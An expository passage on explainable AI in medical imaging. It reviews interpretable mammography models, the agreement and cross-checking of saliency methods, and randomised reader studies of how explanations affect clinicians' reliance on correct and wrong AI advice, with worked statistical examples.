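Some researchers would replace post-hoc explanations with models that are interpretable by design. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built one such model, *IAIA-BL*, for breast masses that a radiologist has already found. It first classifies the edge of the mass, called its margin, as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes). It then estimates the chance of cancer from the margin alone.

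The network compares parts of the new image with 11 stored examples, called prototypes. Each prototype is a small patch from a real training image with a known type of margin, so the program can show it to the doctor. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describe each cell with 512 numbers. Each prototype is also a list of 512 numbers.
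2. For each cell and prototype, the program subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives a distance d, which it converts into a similarity score, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it averages the scores of the nine most similar cells.
4. It combines these averages into a score for each type of margin, and combines the three margin scores into a score for cancer.

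With ε = 0.01, a cell identical to the prototype has a similarity of 4.6. The similarity falls to 0.7 at a distance of 1 and to 0.1 at a distance of 9, so only close matches have much effect. An explanation might show spikes on the new mass beside spikes on a stored one, with the similarity score the network used.

The last step is simple enough to write down:

Cancer score = 6 × spiculated − 16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct

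A final function converts this score to a probability. Anyone can inspect the formula and question it. For example, it is odd that indistinct margins lower the score, because radiologists generally consider them suspicious. This weight may make sense only in combination with the other two, but nobody would have noticed it in an ordinary network.

The model classified margins correctly in 83% of 78 test images. Its AUC for predicting cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a standard network and 0.91 for radiologists at Duke University, who had more information about the patients. The confidence intervals overlap widely. The task was easier than in practice because the researchers had excluded 620 of their 1,136 masses, mostly those with margins partly hidden by other tissue.

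Barnett and colleagues also found that 94% of the area their model highlighted most strongly lay inside the mass, compared with 45% for Grad-CAM on the standard network. The figures were 41% and 21% for the part of the margin that a radiologist had marked as relevant. The comparison gives their model an advantage, because its training penalised it for using other areas and the standard network's training did not.

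### Scoring the difference between two breasts

Other models predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next few years. One of the best known is Mirai, a network trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) write in *AsymMirai* that Mirai's design rules out Grad-CAM, so they looked for another way to find out what the model bases its predictions on.

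The researchers replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, so the two sides matched. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the mammogram showed a lesion that needed attention. This test, which changed the input and used no heatmap, gave good evidence that Mirai relies on differences between the breasts.

They then built AsymMirai, a simpler model that uses only such differences. It keeps Mirai's convolutional layers, which describe each part of each breast in numbers, but drops the complicated later stages. For each of the two standard views, from above and at an angle, it subtracts the numbers for matching places in the left and right breasts and finds the small window with the greatest difference. It then averages the two results to get the risk score. A heatmap of the differences, with a box around the window, shows directly what the model calculated.

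The table gives AUCs on screening mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai and AsymMirai scored the same patients, and a direct comparison found significant differences in performance at all three horizons, although the paper describes their performance as similar and notes that the confidence intervals overlap. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. As Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge, it only partly explains Mirai.

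AsymMirai did much better when it selected nearly the same place in successive mammograms. Among 183 such patients, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92. Doctors could use this consistency to judge which predictions deserve more confidence, but the evidence is limited because the 183 came from a group of 549 patients with consistent windows, and only five of the 549 developed cancer.

### The case for interpretable models, and the replies

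Barnett and colleagues argue that a heatmap is not enough because, as with lung nodules, it cannot show which feature of a mass raised the score. A probability of cancer alone is also of little use, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with a risk above 2%, so risks of 5% and 95% lead to the same decision. If radiologists can see the type of margin the model identified and the examples it compared the mass with, they can check the comparison and overrule the model.

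Such a model can also be easier to repair. The researchers pruned 15 prototypes to 11 with almost no change in performance. AsymMirai's window showed that a breast implant or poor positioning had caused some false alarms, which would not have been visible from Mirai's single number. However, these were selected examples, and Mirai correctly gave a low risk in the implant case.

Networks designed to be interpretable can still learn shortcuts. When Barnett and colleagues first applied this type of network to mammograms, its accuracy was high but it relied on medically irrelevant parts of the images. The design let them see this when they checked, and they corrected it by having a radiologist mark the relevant areas on 30 images and penalising the network for using anything else.

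Each model is also only partly interpretable. In both designs, ordinary convolutional layers produce the numbers that the model compares, and those layers are as hard to interpret as in any other network. The program may give two patches a high similarity score because of their spikes or because of a texture that nobody would notice. AsymMirai likewise shows where the breasts differ, but not what the difference is.

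An interpretable model can also inherit biases from the model it is built on. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.73 for white patients and 0.63 for African American patients, compared with 0.77 and 0.69 for Mirai. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the layers taken from Mirai, whose training data included few African American patients. The gap was visible only when the researchers compared results by group, not in the heatmaps.

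Good explanations do not guarantee good predictions at another hospital either. Moffett and colleagues later tested Barnett's model at several outside hospitals, as Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*. The model still highlighted relevant parts of the masses even where its accuracy on some tasks had fallen, so a radiologist who judged it by its highlighting would not have noticed the decline.

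Neither paper tested its model on radiologists, which is the most important gap. Barnett and colleagues leave this to future work. A wrong answer with a convincing stored example may well mislead readers as much as one with a heatmap. For now, the advantage of these models is that researchers and doctors can examine part of the actual calculation, but neither paper shows that doctors make fewer mistakes with them.

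### Fourteen studies and a large trial

Pesapane and colleagues searched for studies of explainable AI in mammography published between January 2015 and January 2026 and included 14. Six used models interpretable by design, five used post-hoc visual methods, and three explained the contribution of individual features, for example with SHAP. Three of the six studies of interpretable models concern Barnett's model or AsymMirai, so the evidence on such models comes largely from one line of research.

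Five of the 14 studies judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible. Seven measured their quality on internal data, and two tested them across hospitals or datasets. None tested whether the explanations helped readers. In the review's main benchmark of heatmaps, the hottest point fell inside the radiologist's box in 41% of cases with Grad-CAM, 35% with Eigen-CAM and 30% with Grad-CAM++. These rates were barely higher when the researchers counted only cancers the network had correctly detected.

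However, overlap with a lesion is not always the right test of a heatmap, because a model predicting cancer several years ahead may have no lesion to mark. In a cancer-risk study described in the review, heatmaps concentrated on small areas when cancer was less than a year away, but reflected the breast as a whole when it was more than three years away.

The review's narrow search returned only 54 records before screening and missed at least one relevant reader study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*. In that study, four radiologists from one institute classified 200 cropped images of suspicious lesions as benign or malignant, and they performed better with the transparency and interpretability measures. This result conflicts with the larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, but four readers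 are too few to show that radiologists in general would benefit.

The evidence for AI support itself is much stronger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it, and caused no more false alarms. The trial did not compare AI with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations contributed to the gain.

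## Combining several explanation methods

Many researchers apply two or more explanation methods to the same network because every method leaves something out. Grad-CAM marks a broad area without showing which details in it mattered. LIME and SHAP can rank smaller pieces of an image, but the ranking depends on how the program divides the image. No heatmap can show the effect of the patient's age, so some researchers combine a heatmap for the scan with a feature ranking for the patient's records. Others use one method to check another, because they think the network is more likely to have used a region that both methods mark.

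In a systematic review published in April 2026, Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, covered 36 studies from 2020 to 2025, of which ten were about medical imaging, 16 about diagnosis and ten about rehabilitation. Their tables show that 18 of the 36 used more than one method, including five of the ten imaging studies. These were the most common pairs:

| Pair | Studies |
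|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 9 |
| Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, and LIME | 5 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 4 |

Two studies used all three methods, so they are counted in every row. One classified 12,446 kidney CT images as normal, cyst, tumour or stone. Studies that paired SHAP with LIME mostly analysed tables of measurements, while studies of images tended to add LIME or SHAP to a heatmap. The counts are only a rough guide to the field, because the reviewers looked at just the first 20 Google Scholar results for each query.

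Aravindkumar and colleagues describe these combinations as a way to cross-check explanations, but give no figure for how well any two methods agreed. Five studies mentioned evaluating their explanations or getting feedback from clinicians, but none of them systematically tested faithfulness.

A cross-check also requires both methods to explain the same thing. One skin cancer system in the review applied Grad-CAM++ to its convolutional layers and LIME to the final answer, which several later stages produced. If the two maps differed, both could be right, because the later stages might have ignored something the convolutional layers detected.

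### Four explanations of a prostate scan

Gulum, Trombley and Kantardzic (2021) argued for combining methods in *Multiple Interpretations Improve Deep Learning Transparency for Prostate Lesion Detection*. Their network used prostate MRI and the patient's age, weight, height and body mass index to look for lesions. They used Grad-CAM and a plain gradient map to explain how the scan affected the network's output. To explain the effect of the patient's details, they used LIME for the individual and SHAP for the whole group.

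They argued that agreement between methods gives confidence in both the explanation and the diagnosis, while disagreement can expose a misleading explanation. Their evidence came from two example patients, for whom they judged by eye that the brightest pixels of the gradient map clustered in the areas Grad-CAM highlighted.

The paper measures only how well Grad-CAM located lesions on its own. On T2 images, which show the anatomy, Grad-CAM located the lesion in 88 of the 103 images that had one (85%) and marked something on 17 of the 103 that had none. The paper reports this as 174 correct results out of 206, which includes the lesion-free images where Grad-CAM marked nothing. On ADC images, which show how freely water moves through the tissue, Grad-CAM located the lesion in 81 (79%) and gave 21 false alarms. The paper has no comparable figures for the gradient map or for the two methods together,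 so it doesn't show that the combination was better than Grad-CAM alone.

LIME and SHAP both ranked BMI and age as the most important of the patient's details. Gulum and colleagues took this as a sign that the network reasons soundly, and they attribute the second patient's malignant result partly to his high BMI of 28. However, the height and weight they give for him, 200 cm and 80 kg, make a BMI of 20, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. This may be only a misprint, but if the network received the wrong number, both methods ranked a false value as important. The methods describe how a network uses its inputs and cannot check whether those inputs are correct.

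### Nine methods and ten radiologists

The same group then tested explanations on ten radiologists who had no experience with such methods (Trombley, Gulum and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*). Each radiologist looked at 29 T2 images and decided whether each showed a lesion. Five images had no explanation, and each of the other 24 had an explanation from one of six methods. The six were Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and four methods that also display how uncertain the explanation is.

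- BayLIME is a version of LIME that uses Bayesian statistics and shows how much repeated explanations vary.
- BLRP applies relevance propagation to many slightly different versions of the network. The radiologists saw five maps, ranging from the most reliably relevant pixels to the least.
- CXPlain trains a second model to estimate how much each part of the image affects the output, and repeats the training on resampled data to see how much the estimates change.
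- DistDeepSHAP calculates SHAP values against many reference images and gives a confidence interval for each value.

The main result was the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and sensitivity, divided by their sum. The table shows it as a percentage.

| Radiologists saw | Decisions | F1 score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MRI only | 50 | 58.8 (46.2–64.3) |
| MRI and explanation | 80 | 63.9 (53.5–68.4) |
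| MRI, explanation and uncertainty | 160 | 66.8 (62.2–74.4) |

Trombley and colleagues report gains of up to 20%, the largest with BayLIME. That figure is based on four images per radiologist, and the intervals in the table overlap. The radiologists also saw different images with and without explanations, so the images without them may have been harder. An F1 score of 66.8 is low, since a reader who answered "lesion" every time would score 66.7 if half the images contained lesions.

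The network did much better, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 88%, which would give an F1 score of about 86 on such a balanced set. The researchers withheld its answers from the radiologists to avoid biasing them. In the studies of retinal photographs and brain tumours, seeing the answer brought nearly all the benefit, so withholding it here may have removed the most useful part of the network's output. The radiologists were also at a disadvantage because they had only cropped T2 images and would normally look at other types of MRI as well.

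*Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024) repeats these results and adds a similar test of five methods without uncertainty. Ten radiologists, with 12 years of experience on average, judged 20 images with an explanation and five without. They also rated each method's usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Method | Shows uncertainty | Average rating |
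|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | Yes | 3.8 |
| BLRP | Yes | 3.66 |
| DeepLIFT | No | 3.42 |
| DistDeepSHAP | Yes | 3.33 |
| CXPlain | Yes | 3.28 |
| Integrated gradients | No | 3.28 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 3.14 |
| SmoothGrad | No | 2.85 |
| SHAP | No | 2.0 |

The radiologists' ratings in this study are better described as lukewarm than poor, since seven of the nine are above the midpoint of 3. Ud Din and colleagues cite the study as showing that radiologists rated all the methods poorly, and the paper's title suggests the same.

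Reporting the ratings to two decimals overstates their reliability. For the four methods with uncertainty, the usefulness score is the average of ratings for understanding, confidence and justification, so it isn't strictly comparable with the scores of the other five. Many of the averages are multiples of one seventh (3.14 is 22/7 and 3.42 is 24/7, rounded down), which would result from seven raters but not from ten. The radiologists also had to rate how well a map justified the network's answer without seeing that answer, so they may mostly have rated how well the map located the lesion.

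Their comments support this reading. They wanted a map to mark the lesion precisely, but said marking the correct zone of the prostate was almost as good. They complained that the maps often highlighted inflammation of the prostate (prostatitis) instead of the lesion. They found speckled maps distracting and preferred a smooth colour gradient over the scan, which let them see which areas mattered most. Several said a map had led them to a small lesion they had missed.

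The radiologists did not always prefer the methods that helped them most. They rated SHAP lowest, but according to the 2024 paper, SHAP and DeepLIFT were the two methods that improved detection. SmoothGrad made detection worse. The radiologists disliked CXPlain because it marked many irrelevant areas, but it raised sensitivity the most, probably because it gave them more places to check.

Neither paper tested a combination of explanation methods, since every image came with only one. The closest was an added display of uncertainty, which the radiologists found helpful when a map highlighted several areas at once.

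Radiologists may also want kinds of explanation that a second heatmap would not supply. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Among the senior radiologists, 79% said that a heatmap would help make a model explainable, while 86% chose a focus on relevant features of the image. Both groups also chose written explanations and similar cases.

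### Measuring disagreement

Different methods often produce different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered it in their daily work.

One way to measure agreement is to take the top few regions from each map and count how many they share. Another is rank correlation, which compares the order of all the regions. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n regions, with d as the difference between a region's two ranks,

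Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose two methods rank eight regions of a prostate scan:

| Region | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in map 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank in map 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The top three regions are A, B and C in the first map and B, D and E in the second, so the maps share only one. Two random choices of three regions out of eight would share 1.1 on average, so this overlap is no better than chance. But the squared rank differences add up to 22, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 132/504, or 0.74. This apparently strong agreement comes largely from regions F, G and H, which both methods rank low. Most of a medical image is background, so the rank correlation can easily be high even when the methods disagree about the few regions a doctor would look at.

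How much explanation methods agree on medical images depends heavily on how closely related they are. Relevance propagation gave nearly the same maps as gradient times input in the multiple sclerosis study, but quite different maps from guided backpropagation in the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues. Arun and colleagues tried eight methods on chest X-rays, and these differed so much in how well they located pneumonia that they cannot all have highlighted the same areas.

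### When two methods agree and are both wrong

The case for cross-checking explanation methods is that independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, so an explanation they agree on is probably correct. Their agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent.

Suppose a network relies on one of ten regions in a scan, and each of two explanation methods identifies that region 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other nine regions, both methods are right in 36% of cases and both pick the same wrong region in 1.8%, so when they agree, they are right 95% of the time.

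Now suppose that in 20% of cases a sharp edge in the image makes both methods highlight the same wrong region. In the remaining cases each is right 75% of the time, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. Both are right in 45% of cases, and both highlight the same wrong region in about 21%. When they agree, they are therefore right only 69% of the time.

Methods that use the same gradients are especially likely to share mistakes. In the earlier example of bleeding in the eye, where the output had reached its ceiling, a plain gradient map would fail to mark the bleeding. SmoothGrad would also miss it if the noise it adds is small, as would Grad-CAM if the ceiling lies in the layers after the feature maps it uses. Integrated gradients would mark the bleeding correctly, but a majority vote among the four methods would then leave it out.

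Several of the combinations that researchers use are weaker checks because the methods work in similar ways. Gulum and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a plain gradient map. An ovarian cancer study in the review by Aravindkumar and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a saliency map, all of which work backwards through the network from its output. SHAP and LIME, the most common pair, both hide parts of an image, so if the network reacts to the filling rather than the missing tissue, both can be wrong in the same way. Grad-CAM and LIME are a better pair because only Grad-CAM uses gradients.

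Even if independent explanation methods agreed perfectly, they would only show what the network relies on, which could be a letter printed on the film. In that case, a doctor who trusted the diagnosis because the methods agreed would be misled, even though the explanations were correct.

Disagreement between methods is just as hard to interpret. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) summarises the difficulty that Krishna and colleagues identified, which is that users have little evidence about which method to trust, if any, when methods differ. One or both methods may be wrong, or they may use different definitions of importance.

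### Averaging, choosing and training for agreement

One remedy is to average the maps. If their errors are independent, averaging cancels some of them out. If each of m maps has errors with variance σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two maps is ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If four maps each have error variance σ² and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging them reduces the variance to σ²/4, which halves the typical error. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.85σ² and the typical error falls by only 8%. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the maps share.

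Averaging the ranks in the prostate example puts B first, A second and D third, an order that neither method produced. If the network relies mainly on A, the first map was right and averaging made the result worse. Real maps are also harder to average because the methods use different units. Grad-CAM gives only positive values for a few dozen cells, whereas integrated gradients gives positive and negative values for every pixel. The maps have to be scaled before averaging, and the choice of scaling can determine which method dominates.

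Most of the evidence is about averaging within one method, as SmoothGrad does, and it is mixed. Smoothed integrated gradients came last at locating disease in the chest X-ray tests by Arun and colleagues, and SmoothGrad did harm in the prostate study. But combining integrated gradients with SmoothGrad gave steadier maps than Grad-CAM in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues. Averaging seems better at making maps steady than at making them accurate.

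Another remedy is to test each map against the network and keep the most faithful one. In the prostate example, a researcher could hide regions A, B and C, then restore them and hide B, D and E. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in the first case and only to 0.7 in the second, the first map better shows what the network used. This test is more informative than a vote because it measures the network's behaviour. Krishna and colleagues also call for better measures to help users recognise a reliable explanation when methods conflict.

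The same benchmark showed that developers have to repeat this test for each network and type of image. Even the most faithful map may not help a doctor. Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad for its faithfulness, but the neurosurgeons in their study did not do significantly better with it than with the network's answer alone.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training the network for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. The developer can set how much agreement counts. The paper takes no position on whether explanations are trustworthy, and treats them as one of several signals for finding faults in a model.

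A simple case shows what such training can and cannot achieve. If a network's score were just w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and SHAP with zero in place of missing values would all attribute w₁x₁ to the first input and w₂x₂ to the second. The methods would agree perfectly because the model is so simple. They would still agree perfectly if w₂ were zero and x₁ were the brightness of a scanner's label, so that the score depended only on the label.

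## Randomised experiments with right and wrong AI advice

An explanation that makes AI advice more convincing helps doctors when the advice is right and misleads them when it is wrong. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to know which advice is right and compare readings with and without the explanation. Many reader studies could not do this well because the AI made few mistakes or everyone saw the explanation last. Four experiments, with about a thousand clinicians in total, did this better by controlling the quality of the advice and randomising either the explanation or the order in which clinicians saw it.

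### Arrows beside correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 223 physicians in the US and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often have to read X-rays at night or at weekends but have little formal training in it. For four of the cases, chosen at random, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told about half of the participants that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

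In fact, a senior radiologist had prepared all the advice and arrows, and the advice was always correct. The analysis covers six of the cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing for arrows to point at, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (P = 0.12). The radiologists were right so often that they had little room to improve, but the arrows seemed to help them considerably too on the hardest case.

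Gaube and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.30 for the arrows (95% interval 1.37–3.85), but this applies only to advice labelled as human. Their statistical model lets the effect differ by label, and for advice labelled as AI the odds ratio is about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57). The table converts the model's odds into the chance that a non-radiologist new to practice gets a typical case right.

| Advice labelled as coming from | No arrows | Arrows |
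|---|---|---|
| A radiologist | 85% | 93% |
| An AI | 92% | 94% |

The difference between the labels may be due to chance, since the interval for the 0.57 estimate runs from 0.27 to 1.20. Still, the bottom row is the relevant one for what arrows add to an AI product, and the estimated gain there is small.

The scoring also could not separate accurate diagnosis from agreement with the advice. The advice was always correct, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it, and a physician who accepted every suggestion without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows made physicians somewhat more likely to agree, which helps when the advice is correct but would be over-reliance if it were wrong.

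Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this. In an earlier experiment with the same cases and some wrong advice, physicians often failed to reject it, and the researchers expect these participants would have failed too. They left out wrong advice because, with only eight cases, a mistake or two might have discredited the adviser altogether. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it measures only the effect of adding arrows to the advice.

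### Heatmaps from biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model that makes systematic errors. According to The Hospitalist, regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce this kind of harm, but nobody had established that they do. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for inpatients in 13 US states.

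In one experiment, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen and carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible, and a patient could have more than one of these. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

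The heatmaps showed what the models had relied on. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that its explanation highlighted body fat as the basis for the decision (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). The hand-drawn heatmaps in the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues could not have exposed such a fault.

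Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (68.3–77.8). The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of help.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps did not undo the harm from the biased models. With these models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than clinicians who saw only the predictions, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have removed up to about two-thirds of the harm or made it up to about a quarter worse. With the standard model, they seem to have added about 1.5 points, which could also easily be due to chance.

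In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that part of the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Only a clinician who knows that the signs of heart failure are in the heart and lungs would see a heatmap over the soft tissue around the chest as a warning. Even that clinician could think the highlighting was reasonable, because obesity does raise the risk of heart failure. The participants were not radiologists, who read chest X-rays all day and might have noticed more.

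In one respect the test favoured the heatmaps, since at least some of them pointed at the fault.

### Boxes, examples and wrong advice

In 2024 RSNA, the North American radiological society, announced the results of an experiment that varied the kind of explanation and whether the advice was correct. The senior researchers were Paul Yi, a radiologist, and Chien-Ming Huang, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. The researchers used eight chest X-ray cases that Gaube's group had selected earlier, and told participants that the suggestions came from an AI as good as an expert.

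Each participant received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones, chosen at random. Some participants saw a local explanation, which concerns the specific image and here was a box around the important area. Others saw a global explanation, which is meant to convey how the tool works in general and here was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. Three radiologists made both kinds by hand to imitate a good system, so the experiment tested the form of the explanation and not its faithfulness.

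The table gives the physicians' accuracy, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the numbers of correct answers. The calculation doesn't account for each physician having read several cases, so the true intervals are probably somewhat different.

| Advice | Box on the image | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (90.7–94.9) | 85.3% (82.8–87.9) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (17.5–29.6) | 26.1% (20.5–31.6) |

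Physicians' accuracy was about 60 to 70 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice. The difficulty of the cases cannot explain this gap, because the same X-rays came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. One X-ray showed a dislocation where the collarbone meets the breastbone. All 75 physicians who saw the correct diagnosis with a box got it right. Another 23 saw a box with the wrong diagnosis, a thickened patch of lung lining, and only 3 of them identified the dislocation.

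When the advice was correct, physicians were significantly more accurate with the boxes than with the examples (P < 0.001). When it was wrong, their accuracy was 2.5 points lower with the boxes, but this could easily be chance (P = 0.39). Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment had little power to detect such a harm.

The physicians' timing suggests that the boxes did carry a risk. With boxes, they spent about 19 seconds on correct advice and about 20 on wrong advice, so as a group they hardly slowed down for errors. With the examples, the times were about 23 and 24 seconds. Yi and Huang's team also measured what they call simple trust, which is high when a physician agrees with the advice quickly. Boxes raised it whether the advice was right or wrong. Huang warned in RSNA's announcement that such trust risks over-reliance.

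A doctor who agrees quickly with the AI may still have checked its advice, because a box marks where to look and so can make correct advice faster to verify. This is a weaker explanation for quick agreement with wrong advice, since a careful check of the boxed area should often have led her to disagree.

When the advice was correct, the boxes helped non-radiologists more than the examples did only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped radiologists more only if it reported low confidence. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally useful, although the boxes led to clearly more correct answers.

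Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than the AI's suggestion alone, a comparison that a hospital would want. The form of written explanations matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that one format raised the risk that radiologists would follow incorrect advice.

### Fifty head scans, read three times

The largest of the four experiments by number of readings concerned intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, and it appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices (doctors from other fields or medical trainees) from ten countries.

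Each participant assessed the same 50 head CT cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The order was random. The AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases. This design gives up to 18,750 readings, compared with 1,332 in the analysis of Gaube's chest X-ray experiment. It also lets researchers compare each reader's performance across the three conditions, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill.

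Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the main results for correct advice with annotations, mostly compared with no AI:

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | odds ratio 1.84 | 1.49 to 2.28 | No AI |
| Confidence | +0.15 | 0.09 to 0.22 | No AI |
| Reading time | −1.81 seconds | −3.78 to 0.16 | No AI |
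| Rated usefulness | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.20 | Prediction without annotations |

For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 1.84 means an accuracy of 88%. This substantial gain combines the effect of a correct answer with the effect of the annotations. In the studies of retinal photographs and brain tumours, nearly all the improvement came from the answer, and the same could be true here.

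Comparing the annotated prediction with the plain one isolates the effect of the explanation. According to the preprint's abstract, annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with a haemorrhage, but the abstract doesn't give the difference in accuracy. The table's only figure for this comparison is the usefulness rating, and the prostate and chest X-ray experiments showed that ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. Neither the abstract nor Yesil's summary specifies whether a network or a person made the annotations, so the result is also hard to apply to a particular heatmap method.

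The preprint takes its title from the finding that readers lost more accuracy overall by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) than by following wrong advice (over-reliance). They tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain, and annotations made them reject less of it. The abstract does not report how annotations affected over-reliance, so they may have helped readers tell good advice from bad, or only made all advice more persuasive.

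### How often the advice is wrong

The result also depends on the mix of advice. Each reader saw 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, and so had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. A reader could therefore make more errors through under-reliance than over-reliance, even if they were much more likely to follow a wrong prediction than to reject a correct one.

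Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 1,000 scans shows a haemorrhage. Working alone, she makes 200 errors. With the AI, she rejects 15% of its correct answers and follows 40% of its wrong ones. Each of these decisions is an error, because the question has only two possible answers.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Errors from rejecting good advice | Errors from following bad advice | Total |
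|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 40 | 175 |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 40% | 90 | 160 | 250 |

Her habits are the same in every row, but under-reliance is the larger problem when 10% or 20% of the answers are wrong, and over-reliance is the larger problem when 40% are wrong. The two are equal at about 27%.

When 20% of the advice is wrong, she makes more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, but she makes 200 errors in total with or without the AI. Her errors fell from 160 to 120 on the 800 scans with correct advice and rose from 40 to 80 on the 200 with wrong advice. The 120 errors are mostly a missed opportunity, because she would have made at least as many on those scans without the AI, but half of the 80 are new. Under-reliance is the bigger problem if she is compared with a perfect user of the AI, but over-reliance matters more to someone asking whether the AI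 has made patients worse off.

Now suppose an explanation makes the AI more persuasive, so that she rejects only 10% of the good advice but follows 60% of the bad. Her total errors become 150, 200 and 300 in the three rows. The explanation helps if 10% of the answers are wrong, makes no difference at 20% and does harm at 40%. In general, if an explanation raises accuracy by *a* points on correct advice and lowers it by *b* points on wrong advice, it stops being worthwhile when the share of wrong advice exceeds

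a / (a + b)

Here the limit is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. The formula gives all errors equal weight. If the errors caused by bad advice were twice as harmful as other errors, for example because most of them were missed haemorrhages, the limit would fall to about 11%.

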